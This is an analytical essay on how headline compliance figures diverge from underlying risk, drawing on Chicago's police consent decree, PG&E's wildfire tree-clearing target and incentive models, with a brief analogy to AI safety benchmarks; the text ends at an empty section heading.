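# Compliance figures and the risks behind them: consent decrees, regulatory settlements and AI safety benchmarks

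## What a compliance figure is and what it is meant to track

In October 2026, the team that monitors police reform in Chicago reported that the city had reached at least preliminary compliance with about 99% of the requirements in a federal court order, but full compliance with only about a third (Hecke, *CPD reaches preliminary compliance with 99% of federal consent decree requirements*, 2026).

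A compliance figure is a number that a court, a regulator or the public uses to judge whether an institution is doing what an order, a settlement or a safety rule requires. A headline figure is a compliance figure that has come to represent the institution's compliance as a whole. The underlying risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that the rules exist to prevent. In Chicago, that harm is police officers violating residents' constitutional rights. Divergence occurs when a headline figure improves, or stays high, while the underlying risk does not fall.

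Chicago's two numbers are both correct, because the monitors grade each requirement at three levels. WTTW News' *Taxpayers Paid $28.6M Over 7 Years for Chicago’s Police Monitors* (2026) defines them. Preliminary compliance means that officials have finalised a written policy. Secondary compliance means that most officers have been trained in it. Full compliance means that the department has demonstrated, over a period of time under the judge's oversight, that it can follow the rules. A city could in principle reach 99% preliminary compliance before any officer changed what they did on the street.

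### Decrees, settlements and monitors

A consent decree is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order and can enforce. The two sides of a lawsuit negotiate terms instead of fighting the case to the end, and a judge approves them. A party that later breaches the terms violates a court order as well as an agreement. Chicago entered into its decree in January 2019, in *State of Illinois v. City of Chicago*, according to *April Progress Report* by the police department's chief of staff, O'Malley (2026). Cleveland made its agreement with the US Justice Department in 2015.

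A regulatory settlement is an agreement between an institution and the agency that oversees it, usually to close an investigation or a penalty case. Some never go before a judge, so if the institution breaks the terms, the agency has to use its own powers or sue. In practice, the distinction between settlements and consent decrees is unclear. Minneapolis settled with the Minnesota Department of Human Rights after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, and a federal judge later dismissed a separate, proposed federal decree. CBS News' *Latest Minneapolis police reform report praises training policies, accountability* uses both "settlement agreement" and "decree" for the surviving state agreement.

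The monitor is the independent person or team that reports to the court or regulator on compliance. Chicago's monitor is a group of lawyers and public safety specialists led by Maggie Hickey, a former federal prosecutor. It reports twice a year to Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer and can recommend that she punish the city. As of February 2026 it had never recommended punishment, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Police Department’s Compliance With Consent Decree ‘Too Slow’* (2026), though reform groups had pleaded with it to do so.

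Compliance doesn't have to be reported as a percentage, but it nearly always is, partly because the documents are long. Chicago's decree now has 609 paragraphs, too many for a judge or newspaper reader to keep a separate verdict on each in mind. The other reason is that these arrangements are supposed to end, so somebody eventually has to argue that enough of the work is complete, and people settle what is "enough" by counting. In February 2026, Cleveland and the Justice Department asked the court to end the city's decree, claiming "substantial compliance", the legal standard by which a court accepts that an institution has met an order's essential requirements despite minor failures. The monitor's next report credited the police with substantial compliance for paragraphs in three areas and documented none for seven other sections, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Monitor*.

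### From a risk to a headline

A compliance figure is the result of several steps, each of which can leave something out. People turn a risk into obligations, which are the things an institution must do, and then turn each obligation into an indicator, which is the quantity an inspector measures. The indicators add up to a score, which becomes the headline figure.

For example, a city that wants to reduce the risk of tenants dying in fires at night might order the landlord of a block of a hundred flats to keep a working smoke alarm in each one. This obligation is sensible but narrower than the risk, because bad wiring and a locked fire door also kill people. Once a year, an inspector presses the test button in each flat. A beep shows that the battery and horn work that morning, but not that the sensor reacts to smoke or that the tenant will leave the battery in. Ninety-seven alarms beep,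 so the score is 97%. The score doesn't show that the three silent alarms are all on the top floor, farthest from the exit. The landlord then posts a notice in the lobby saying "97% fire-safe", which presents the share of alarms that beeped at the annual test as a measure of the building's fire safety.

Nobody in the building cheated, apart perhaps from whoever worded the notice.

Chicago's decree works the same way. One danger behind it is that supervisors will fail to notice an officer sliding towards misconduct. Paragraphs 583 to 605, O'Malley explains, therefore require an automated system that gives supervisors the information to spot at-risk behaviour early. Supervisors may not act on that information, so a working system addresses only part of the danger. The monitors then assess the paragraphs at the three levels and report totals, and editors choose which total to feature. Police1's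 *Chicago PD reaches preliminary compliance milestone with consent decree* (2026) used the October report's 99% in its summary line, while WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026) used the same report's 32% in its title.

The wording of a compliance figure can also lose precision when others restate it. The Independent Monitoring Team's April report, *Independent Monitoring Report 13* (2026), uses the careful phrase "at least Preliminary compliance". The Chicago Police Department wrote "some level of compliance" in its announcement of that report, with a note below explaining the levels. The department's phrase is accurate but vaguer, and a reader who skips the note could think it means much more than a finished policy document.

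Totals also hide differences in how groups of people are treated. Cleveland's monitor found that over 90% of police stops were constitutional. A joint investigation by News 5 Cleveland and The Marshall Project had found in 2024 that the city's police stop and search Black drivers at far higher rates than white drivers. Both findings can be true, because the 90% figure does not measure how stops are distributed by race. Officers may have lawful grounds for each stop and still stop mostly people from one group.

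### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

All of that can happen even when nobody is trying to influence the figure. Two well-known laws, one from economics and one from social research, concern the effects of trying to influence it.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist at the Bank of England, stated his law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The paper came out in 1976, and *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists it as the first reference to the law.

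Goodhart had monetary policy in mind. Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they targeted the quantity of money. Each country chose the definition of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income in current prices, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart describes this in a first-person account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He grants that the oil shock and property crash of those years might have weakened any such relationship, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for exactly the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

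Goodhart says he meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version that most people know came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is easier to remember and makes the claim stronger, because it omits Goodhart's "tend to".

Goodhart also gives two reasons for the collapse. The familiar one is that the people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target. The other, which people usually leave out, is that the authority that set the target wants to claim success, so it may change its own behaviour or look away when it sees the other side manipulating the result. In a consent decree, the second reason could apply to whoever negotiated the terms and has to defend them years later, as well as to the police.

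Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote the best-known statement of his law for the proceedings of a seminar held in September 1974, though earlier versions date back to 1969. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, people trusted Chicago's census returns but were suspicious of its vote counts, even though the votes had far more safeguards. Campbell agreed with them, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas nobody had used census data for political decisions until recently, so there had been little reason to tamper with it.

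The two laws overlap, and writers often treat them as one. Goodhart's law concerns a relationship between two quantities, which can break down even when everyone acts honestly. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, for example, customers move their money into another kind, and the old statistical relationship no longer holds. Campbell's law concerns an indicator used to make decisions, and adds the claim that the work itself gets worse. For a police decree, Goodhart's law suggests that the share of obligations met will become a poorer guide to how officers behave. Campbell's law suggests some damage to the policing as well, for instance if officers put less effort into duties that nobody counts.

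### Bad measures, worn-out measures and false reports

Many misleading figures are cases of neither law, because the measure never tracked the danger. Charles, in *Chicago PD superintendent*, reported an example from a court hearing. Chicago police told Judge Pallmeyer that they recover contraband in more than 90% of the home searches they carry out under warrant, and that they had carried out nearly 1,400 such searches in 2019 and 230 in 2025. If the 90% holds for 2025, officers found contraband in a little over 200 homes that year. In 2019 they could have matched that number with a success rate of about one in seven. Pallmeyer asked whether leaving more weapons and drugs in people's homes was really a positive result, and the superintendent agreed that things were "being left on the table".

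The success rate may be a fair measure of how well officers choose their targets. It was never a measure of how much danger remains behind closed doors, and no amount of honesty or pressure would alter that. (Nor does the drop in searches prove that the danger grew. Murders and nonfatal shootings fell over recent years, and the drop in searches followed a mistaken raid on a woman's home in 2019, which is a harm of its own.)

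A good measure can also decay under pressure. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that the law concerns real patterns, not spurious ones, and that these depend heavily on the institutions in place when people collected the data, so they may disappear if the institutions change. Campbell's example was school tests, which he thought could be valuable indicators as long as teachers taught for general competence. An experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how far each pupil's test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Pupils did give those answers, but their scores were no longer evidence of what they had learned.

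In a false report, the number is wrong. Campbell gives the example of police officers who, under pressure over their department's clearance rate (the proportion of crimes solved), left citizens' complaints unrecorded or recorded them only once the crimes were solved. He notes that this is hard to catch because there is no independent record of the complaints.

These problems need very different repairs. An auditor might find the missing complaints by going through the files. But an auditor could check every search warrant in Chicago and confirm the 90% figure without answering the judge's question, which needs a different measure. Texarkana would need a test that the contractors had not seen, or a contract that did not pay by the score.

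### Safety benchmarks and system cards

In artificial intelligence, the indicator can be a safety benchmark score and the report can be a system card. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare how safely AI models behave. It might consist of several hundred requests for dangerous help, scored by the share that a model refuses. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, and it often includes benchmark scores. As in a decree, the chain starts with a risk, here that someone uses the model to do harm, and leads to a law or company policy that calls for testing, then to a set of prompts, a refusal rate and finally a sentence in an announcement. There is usually no judge, and often no monitor either, since developers run many of the tests themselves.

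### Why anyone uses numbers

Courts and regulators use a fixed count because asking a sensible person whether things have improved leaves discretion to both that person and the institution. Campbell met this problem when he proposed admitting people to social programmes strictly by a score. He found that administrators resisted because they like to be free to make exceptions, even to rules they wrote themselves. A fixed count takes away some of that freedom. It is harder for an official to describe reform as "well under way" for a decade when monitors publish a compliance percentage every six months.

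Numbers also let people compare institutions with each other and, especially, with their own performance a year earlier. Pallmeyer called Chicago's compliance "too slow" in February 2026. The share in full compliance rose from 25% to 32% in the six months to the end of June, which gives her and the public at least some basis for judging that complaint. A court also needs terms it can enforce. It can determine whether a majority of officers have completed a course, but a lawyer for the city could argue indefinitely about what "treat residents fairly" means, even though that is the decree's purpose.

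Despite his pessimism, Campbell did not want to give up measuring. He hoped that several imperfect indicators together would be harder to corrupt than one, though he acknowledged that another scholar doubted it. He also wanted watchdogs from outside the institution, like the outside evaluator who caught the contractors in Texarkana.

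## Counting obligations as if they were equal

Twice a year, Chicago's monitors decide which of the three levels each numbered paragraph of the decree has reached, then calculate the city's score by dividing the number of paragraphs at each level by the total. Every paragraph counts equally, however much it requires of the city. The Independent Monitoring Team knows that this is crude, and warns in a footnote to its April report that some requirements take more effort than others, and that the number of requirements and the work they involve "can vary substantially within each paragraph".

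### How a paragraph moves up

The city has to prove compliance, so a paragraph is rated at no level until the monitors decide that the city has supplied enough evidence, even if the work is well under way. The three levels usually stand for policy, training and practice. Where the monitors name a threshold for training in the April report, it is 95% of the staff who need the course, much stricter than the "majority of officers" in news accounts. The city must keep a paragraph in full compliance for one or two years before the court will release the city from that requirement.

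Many paragraphs involve no policy or training, so the monitors adapt the levels for them. Paragraph 605, for example, requires the city to fund the early-warning system for at-risk officers. The city reached preliminary compliance in late 2025, after it produced documents showing "adequate funding" for software that a contractor was still developing.

Even a finding of full compliance depends on what the monitors choose to examine. Paragraph 158 requires the department's use-of-force policies to promote trust between police and residents. The monitors found full compliance after reviewing the department's community engagement and its use of public comments when it revised the policies. In response, the Illinois attorney general's office, which brought the original lawsuit, urged them to develop a specific way to tell whether the policies build trust. The monitors' survey had put trust in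 the department at 35% in 2024, up from 20% in 2022 but slightly below 37% in 2020. WTTW's *Reform Groups Say CPD's Increased Use of Force Violates the Consent Decree* (2025) reports that a coalition of reform groups had complained in September 2025 of a significant rise in how often officers used force. The rise could reflect better recording rather than rougher policing, so it doesn't prove the monitors wrong. But a resident told that the department had fully met the trust requirement would probably not guess that the evidence was mostly about consultation.

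### Several percentages from one report

The October report covers the first half of 2026. By the end of June, according to Hecke, the city had reached at least preliminary compliance with 546 of the decree's 552 original paragraphs (99%), at least secondary compliance with 428 (78%), and full compliance with 188 (34%).

These percentages add up to 211% because the monitors count each paragraph at every level it has reached. Six paragraphs had reached no level, 118 had only a policy or its equivalent, 240 had got as far as training but not practice, and 188 had reached practice.

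WTTW News reported 32% in full compliance, not 34%, because it counted 609 paragraphs. The extra 57 concern investigatory stops, pat-downs and the enforcement of loitering ordinances, which the city and the state added to the decree in June 2023. Only about seven of those 57 can have been in full compliance, since 32% of 609 is about 195 and 34% of the original 552 is about 188. Reporting the original paragraphs separately is reasonable because it keeps the figures comparable with earlier years, but the most favorable figure, 99%, therefore leaves out the section on when police may stop and search people in the street.

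The total will keep changing. In April the monitors planned to start assessing eight more of the stop paragraphs, which would bring the total to 617. They also expect to stop assessing paragraphs once the city has sustained full compliance for long enough, as they already have for the office of the deputy inspector general for public safety. If fifty of the 188 fully compliant paragraphs were removed from the count for this reason, the share in full compliance would fall from 34% to 27%, even if the city's compliance with the other paragraphs had not changed.

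### Light paragraphs and heavy ones

In the City of Chicago's published text of the decree, paragraph 537 requires the police superintendent and three other officials, or their designees, to attend the Police Board's public meetings. The monitors rated the city in full compliance with it at the end of 2025. Paragraph 494 requires each police district to have two "accountability sergeants" who investigate complaints against officers, and the city was not in compliance with it at any level on that date. Most districts had named a primary sergeant and a backup, but in many of them the backup did other work unless the primary was away. The monitors had been raising this problem since 2022.

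Those two paragraphs cancel out in the score, but slow investigations have consequences outside it. Charles reports in *Chicago PD to hire more civilian investigators to tackle misconduct case backlog* that the department's internal affairs bureau received a little over 5,300 complaints in 2025. The bureau had closed 834 disciplinary cases in 2024, only 294 of them within six months. An assistant attorney general told the court that delays often mean officers face no consequences at all, and nobody has made a similar claim about a vacant seat on the Police Board.

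Counting every paragraph equally gives more weight to subjects that the drafters split into more paragraphs. The early-warning system takes up 23 paragraphs, about 4% of the original decree. The section on accountability and transparency has 139 and the section on recruitment, hiring and promotion has 12, so accountability counts for more than eleven times as much. Accountability may deserve that much more weight, but the ratio comes from how lawyers numbered a document in 2019, and they didn't intend the numbering to be used for scoring.

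### Who investigates a death

A 2016 Illinois law requires police departments to let an outside law enforcement agency conduct the criminal investigation when an officer is involved in someone's death. No investigator on the case may work for the officer's department. The consent decree specifically requires Chicago to comply with this law.

Chicago detectives still investigate every death that a Chicago officer causes. In November 2026 the coalition of reform groups told Judge Pallmeyer that the department had neither complied nor made substantial progress, according to WTTW News' *CPD's Refusal to Allow Outside Agency to Investigate Deaths Caused by Officers* (2026). Using state data, the coalition counted 40 people who were killed by officers or died in custody in the seven and a half years since the decree took effect. It asked the monitors to call a meeting with the city, the police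 and the attorney general's office within 45 days, and said it planned to ask the judge for an order.

The Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA) does examine these deaths, but it determines whether the officer followed department policy, while the duty in dispute concerns crimes. COPA can share its findings with the county prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges. *State Law Allows Chicago's Police Misconduct Agency to Investigate Fatal Police Shootings* (WTTW News, 2026) reports that COPA had investigated 138 deaths between its creation in 2017 and January 2026. It also reports that a judge ruled, over the police union's objections, that state law permits this work. The gap between 138 and 40 is large, but the counts cover different periods and come from different records, so neither can confirm the other.

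According to the monitors, the city says it has been looking for a way to comply. It has explored having the Illinois State Police take all the cases, as most Illinois departments do, creating a regional task force, or seeking an exemption from the law. The city and the State Police couldn't reach an agreement, which left the task force and the exemption. At a hearing on 20 October 2026, the attorney general's office recommended a task force drawn from several agencies. Chris Wells, who leads the office's public interest division, argued that public confidence depends heavily on who investigates. The interim superintendent, Fred Waller, said he wouldn't oppose the change. The coalition responds that police leaders haven't committed to any concrete steps.

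Readers can't tell what grade this duty has from the April report's discussion of the state law, because the monitors give their ratings by paragraph number and that discussion cites no paragraph. The October totals narrow the possibilities. If the duty is one of the original paragraphs that the monitors assess, either it is among the six with no compliance or the city has received some credit for it while its own detectives still do the investigating. The duty counts as one paragraph in 552, so moving it from no compliance to full compliance would raise the headline figure by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

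In their written comments, the monitors treat some paragraphs as more important than others. In April they called the department's policies on officer-involved shootings and deaths "arguably one of the most important requirements" of the decree. Revised policies, which set out how the department's own personnel and its Investigative Response Team handle such incidents, took effect on 30 June, the last day of the period the October report covers. The policies may well be good, but the coalition objects that the investigators work for the department.

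### Adding weights

The count is a simple average. Let $c_i$ be 1 if obligation $i$ is met and 0 if it isn't, for $n$ obligations. The unweighted score is

$$S = \frac{\sum c_i}{n}$$

To let some obligations matter more, give each one a weight $w_i$, which stands for how much of the underlying risk it is supposed to prevent:

$$W = \frac{\sum w_i c_i}{\sum w_i}$$

A hypothetical decree has 100 obligations. The institution has met all 95 of the light ones, which have a weight of 1 each, and none of the 5 heavy ones, which have a weight of 40 each. The same findings give an unweighted score of 95% and a weighted score of 32%, because the obligations it has met account for 95 of the total weight of 295 (95 + 200).

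Milder weights may change the result very little. The table shows compliance at the end of 2025 in four sections of Chicago's decree, calculated from the Independent Monitoring Team's counts.

| Section | Paragraphs | At least preliminary | At least secondary | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wellness and support | 36 | 100% | 94% | 42% |
| Accountability and transparency | 139 | 95% | 84% | 32% |
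| Data collection, analysis and management | 42 | 98% | 38% | 14% |
| Stops, pat-downs and loitering | 57 | 79% | 18% | 9% |

If every paragraph counts equally, 26% of these 274 paragraphs were in full compliance. Giving each of the four sections equal weight, so that the 36 paragraphs on officer wellness count as much as the 139 on accountability, lowers the figure only to 24%. Other weightings can move it as low as 9%, if nearly all the weight is on street stops, or as high as 42%, if nearly all of it is on officer wellness. An advocate could therefore change the figure considerably by choosing the weights.

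Failing a single duty barely lowers the score unless that duty has a very large weight. Suppose Chicago had fully met all its original paragraphs except one on outside investigations, and that each of the other 551 had a weight of 1. If the unmet duty had a weight of 40, the score would still be 93%. Lowering it to 90% would take a weight of about 61. The score stays high because an average lets compliance with the other paragraphs offset the one failure.

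Partial credit raises the same difficulty, because nothing in the decree supports any particular set of fractions. For example, if a written policy earned a third of a point, training two thirds and practice a full point, Chicago would score 70% on the October totals.

### Who would set the weights

An obvious objection to weighting the obligations is that it would give the city and the monitors 552 weights to argue about, when they already argue about the ratings. For paragraph 88, on people in mental health crisis, the monitors wanted a strategy for collecting data on force, injuries and arrests in such calls. In its comments on the April report, the city argued that the documents it had handed over, together with its plans to improve the data, were enough for secondary compliance.

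They would also start with very different weights. *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), published by PORAC, a California police association with an obvious interest in the matter, objects that departments must meet every requirement whether or not they need it, and calls compliance a matter of "simply checking boxes". A police chief who agreed would give many paragraphs a weight near zero. The reform coalition would presumably give outside investigations a very large weight, but even there the right number is unclear. Wells's argument was about public confidence, and a person could accept it completely and still doubt that outside investigators would reduce deaths.

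A plain count also uses weights, all equal to 1, and nobody has had to defend them, so this objection is weaker than it looks. If the parties published weights when they signed a decree, before either knew which duties would prove difficult, they would at least have to give reasons. They could also publish the score under several sets of weights. A city that scored well under all of them would have a much stronger claim to be complying than one that scored well only when attending a meeting counted as much as staffing an investigation.

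Ranking obligations may be enough, and it requires less agreement than weighting them. People can agree that one duty comes before another without agreeing that it is worth 40 of them. The monitor of the Rikers Island jails in New York City argued in September 2026 that requirements need to be prioritised. A duty may come first because breaching it would be serious or because other duties depend on it. In Chicago, the monitors trace problems in the crisis intervention unit, the supervision of patrol officers and the review of force to staffing. In March 2026, the city published a long-awaited study of how it assigns its officers. Six months later, WTTW News reported, the department was still developing a plan to act on it. A compliance count does not distinguish a staffing shortage that delays compliance with dozens of paragraphs from an unfiled form.

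### Gates

A gate stops an institution from making up for a critical failure with minor successes. The parties name a few duties in advance and cap the score until the institution has met them all. If the uncapped score is $S$ and the cap is $k$, the headline figure is $S$ when the institution has met every named duty, and the smaller of $S$ and $k$ otherwise. With a cap of 50%, the invented decree above scores 50% instead of 95%. Driving examiners use the strictest version, in which one dangerous fault fails the candidate.

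Courts already do something similar when they decide whether to end a decree. WYSO's *Judge rejects Cleveland's request to end federal police consent decree* (2026) reports that the judge refused in May 2026 because the city still had "a ways to go" before it complied with all of the agreement's material sections. Chicago's 99% preliminary compliance isn't enough to end its decree either. So the plain count misleads courts less than it misleads the public, who hear the percentage but not the conditions for release.

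A gate still requires someone to choose the named duties, which reopens the argument over weights, though the argument should be shorter with only five items. A gate can also hold down an institution's score because of somebody else's decision. Chicago couldn't make the Illinois State Police take its cases, and residents couldn't tell from a score frozen for that reason whether training or supervision had improved. Publishing the uncapped score beside the capped one would solve most of these problems.

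The wording of the gate matters more. If it required Chicago to "comply with the state law on officer-involved deaths", the city could pass it by getting an exemption from that law, the third of its options. The score would jump while the same detectives went on investigating their own department. An exemption would not be enough to pass a gate that required investigators from outside the department to handle every such death.

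### Policy and training first

Defenders of the present system can fairly say that a police department has to write a policy and teach it to officers before supervisors can enforce it. A score that gave credit only for changed practice would have stayed near zero while Chicago was rewriting its policies, and a judge would have had trouble telling slow progress from none. The attorney general's office made roughly this point in April, when it called a published policy only the first step towards reform and commended the city's police department for having taken that step on nearly every requirement.

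This is a good argument for having three levels. It doesn't show that every paragraph deserves the same weight, because a city can write the policy first and train officers afterward for important and trivial duties alike. The argument also gets weaker with time, since a low share of paragraphs in full compliance, which meant little in the decree's second year, means more in its eighth. And it hardly applies to outside investigations, where the main obstacle has been finding another agency to do the work, which training Chicago's own officers won't solve.

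## Effort that moves to whatever is counted

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to about 16 million people in Northern California, measured its main tree-clearing programme in miles of power line. Every mile counted equally, as every paragraph did in Chicago's decree, so a mile through dense forest added as much to the total as a mile across open grass where the crew found nothing to cut.

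PG&E began its "enhanced vegetation management" programme in 2019, after its equipment had started a series of wildfires and the company had gone into bankruptcy. In June 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. The programme was supposed to go beyond routine trimming in areas of high fire threat. Between 2017 and 2020, vegetation touching electrical equipment caused about 44% of the ignitions that PG&E had to report in those areas, according to its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), which it filed with the federal court overseeing its criminal probation.

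### A target of 1,800 miles

PG&E was on probation over a 2010 gas pipeline explosion, and the court had appointed a monitor, Mark Filip. Courthouse News reported his October 2020 letter to the judge. PG&E's risk model had rated 100 circuits (stretches of power line) much riskier than the other 596, but crews did about 59% of their 2019 work on the lower-risk ones. Filip wrote that the company had neglected its model as it pushed to meet that year's target of 2,455 miles.

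The 59% is less damning than it sounds, since the other 41% of the work went to only a seventh of the circuits. Another of Filip's figures is harder to excuse, because 92% of the miles that crews covered towards the target through November 2019 needed no tree trimming, which let PG&E add them to its total quickly. On a preliminary count, that share fell to 57% in 2020.

A mileage total also doesn't measure how carefully inspectors looked. Filip's team found that inspectors missed 11.4 hazards per mile in mid-2019, 1.1 per mile after PG&E improved their training, and 4.82 per mile in 2020. The 2020 figure is less reliable because quarantine restrictions and field conditions reduced the team's sample, as Filip explained in his letter, *Information Request Regarding Monitor Team Field Inspections* (2020).

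The target for 2020 was 1,800 miles. A progress sheet for PG&E's *Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2020) listed 1,624 miles at the end of September, labeled "90% completed". Three days earlier, the Zogg Fire had started, which killed four people and which state investigators later attributed to PG&E's equipment. Neither one fire nor a count of miles is enough to determine whether the network as a whole had become safer.

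By 3 January 2021, PG&E's crews had completed about 1,878 miles on 161 circuits, or 104% of the target. In its *Audit Report on PG&E’s Implementation of their Enhanced Vegetation Management Program* (2021), the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, compared the locations of this work with PG&E's own risk rankings. Depending on the ranking, the 20 riskiest circuits had received 3.2% or 4.9% of the work. Crews had done no work in 2020 on four of the 20 riskiest circuits by one ranking and nine by another.

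Twenty circuits are a small part of a large network, so a low share doesn't by itself prove neglect. But crews worked on an average of between 4% and 5% of the high-threat miles on each top-20 circuit, compared with about 7% of the roughly 25,500 miles in high-threat districts across the whole network. The comparison is rough, and crews may have cleared parts of the riskiest circuits in 2019, but it suggests that PG&E would have covered more of those circuits if it had chosen its miles at random.

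### Three rankings

The auditors had to use more than one ranking because PG&E had sent them three. The list they received in September 2020 came from a model built in 2018. In November, while disputing an inspection report, PG&E first mentioned that it had replaced this model with a "Risk Value Overlay", and it sent that list in December. In January 2021 it sent a third list and explained that the 2018 model had always been the only wildfire model and that the overlay added further scores to it.

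Only four of the top 20 circuits on the September list were still in the top 20 in January. Miwuk 1701 fell from first to 63rd, and Woodacre 1101 fell from second to 180th.

The overlay also had problems. It scored each circuit on wildfire, capacity, reliability, planned power shutoffs and safety, and averaged the five scores with equal weights. The auditors understood a high score to mean high risk on the first four scales but low risk on the safety scale. If they were right, a greater safety risk would have moved a circuit down the list of priorities.

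None of the lists seems to have had much effect on the crews' work. When the auditors asked for evidence of how staff used the rankings, PG&E replied that each region had received a "total year-end mileage target" and a set of circuits to work on. The auditors concluded that PG&E was planning by targets like these instead of by risk.

On 15 April 2021, CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021) placed PG&E on the first step of enhanced oversight, a six-step process that can end with the company losing its right to operate. One trigger for the process was missing the numbers in a wildfire plan, and another was making too little progress on "risk-driven investments". PG&E had hit its mileage number, and the commissioners relied on the second trigger.

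PG&E didn't contest the main finding. Daily Energy Insider's *Pacific Gas & Electric takes steps to improve enhanced vegetation management* reports that its officials acknowledged that the regulator and the monitor had raised the same concerns before, and that the company was already moving from a programme based on miles to one based on risk. CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* (2022) summarises three reasons PG&E gave in May for what had happened in 2020. Crews had spent part of the year finishing work left over from 2019. The overlay had mixed wildfire risk with four other factors. And PG&E's goal had been to do 50% of the work on the riskiest 50% of circuits, which crews could roughly have met by choosing circuits at random.

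These reasons describe poor planning, which can misdirect work even when nobody is trying to meet a numerical target. In an example from Filip's letter, PG&E had meant to do climbing inspections of 967 transmission structures in high-threat areas by the end of August 2020, but it inspected none of them and inspected 1,000 towers elsewhere. Filip blamed human error, weak oversight and miscommunication. So the location of the work doesn't prove that the mileage target caused the problem. The regional targets and the many miles without trimming make that more likely, because a manager who needed miles by December would produce both.

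### Two tasks, one of them measured

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why a reward for one part of a job can damage the rest of it. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. Effort on either task tires the worker, so the more the worker is already doing in total, the harder it is to do more of either.

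Here is a simplified version. Let $e_1$ be effort on the measured task, such as covering miles, and $e_2$ effort on the unmeasured one, such as clearing the most dangerous places. The employer pays a reward $\alpha$ for each unit of $e_1$. The worker also cares about doing both jobs properly, to a degree $b$, though the satisfaction tails off as the worker does more. The worker's payoff is

$$U = \alpha e_1 + \left(b e_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2\right) + \left(b e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}e_2^2\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2)^2$$

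where the last term is the cost of total effort. The worker keeps adding unmeasured effort until the extra satisfaction, $b - e_2$, equals the extra cost, $e_1 + e_2$. Therefore

$$e_2 = \frac{b - e_1}{2}$$

and each additional unit of measured effort takes away half a unit of unmeasured effort. The same reasoning for the measured task gives $\alpha + b - e_1 = e_1 + e_2$. Solving the two equations together,

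$$e_1 = \frac{b + 2\alpha}{3}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{b - \alpha}{3}$$

until $\alpha$ reaches $b$, after which the worker puts no effort at all into the unmeasured task.

The table uses $b = 9$ and the assumption that a unit of unmeasured effort removes five times as much risk as a unit of measured effort.

| Reward $\alpha$ | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Total effort | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
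| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

As the reward rises, the measured output triples and the amount of risk removed halves, even though the workers work harder in each row than in the one above. This is effort diversion, in which workers move effort from unmeasured duties to measured ones. They report their output honestly, so an auditor who checked the records would find them accurate.

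The result depends on the factor of five. With these preferences, a stronger reward reduces the total benefit only if unmeasured effort is worth more than twice as much as measured effort. If the two were worth the same, the risk removed would rise from 6 to 9 and the employer would be right to pay the bonus. So whether a mileage target did harm in California depends on how much more dangerous the neglected lines were, and PG&E's rankings differed on that.

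The effect of a reward also depends on how much the workers care about the tasks. If they don't care about either ($b = 0$), any reward leads them to put no effort into the unmeasured task. If they care a great deal, a modest reward shifts only a little of their effort.

Tasks can also help each other. Replace the cost of total effort with $\tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2^2 + c\,e_1 e_2$, where $c$ stands for how much one task gets in the way of the other. Setting $c = 1$ gives back the original model. The worker now chooses

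$$e_2 = \frac{b - c\,e_1}{2}$$

If $c$ is zero, rewarding the measured task does not change effort on the other. If $c$ is negative, the reward increases effort on both. This could happen when a crew has driven up a forest road to clear a counted mile and can easily check the dangerous trees around the next bend.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do best to reward the measured one only weakly, or to pay a flat wage. In the table, risk falls most in the row with no reward. But this advice assumes that people will do a decent job without a bonus, and a regulator could reasonably be unwilling to assume that of a company that had just pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

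### Where a mile is easy

George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) deals with a related problem, where there is only one kind of effort, but its results vary with local conditions. The worker sees those conditions before deciding how hard to work, but the employer doesn't see them.

Suppose a unit of effort adds $p$ to the measure and $v$ to what the employer really wants, and that effort $e$ costs the worker $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$. A worker who gets a bonus $\beta$ for each unit of the measure will choose $e = \beta p$, so effort goes where the measure responds most. The best bonus is

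$$\beta^* = \frac{E[vp]}{E[p^2]}$$

where $E$ means the average over all the conditions that workers meet. The bonus should be large when $v$ and $p$ tend to be high in the same places, and small when they don't.

A company might have equal numbers of open and forested lines. A unit of effort clears four miles and removes one unit of risk on an open line, but clears one mile and removes four units of risk on a forested line. The best bonus per mile is about 0.47, and it leads crews to put four times as much effort into open lines as into forested ones. After subtracting the cost of effort, the company gets about 22% of the benefit it could have had by paying for risk removed.

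A manager could easily miss this because miles cleared and risk removed both go up when crews work harder. Over several years the two totals might rise and fall together, making the mileage count look like a good guide to safety. Baker argues that the employer should ask how one more unit of effort changes each total, and where. PG&E's crews could cover miles fastest where there was nothing to trim, and those miles did the least to prevent fires.

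### Searches that nobody made

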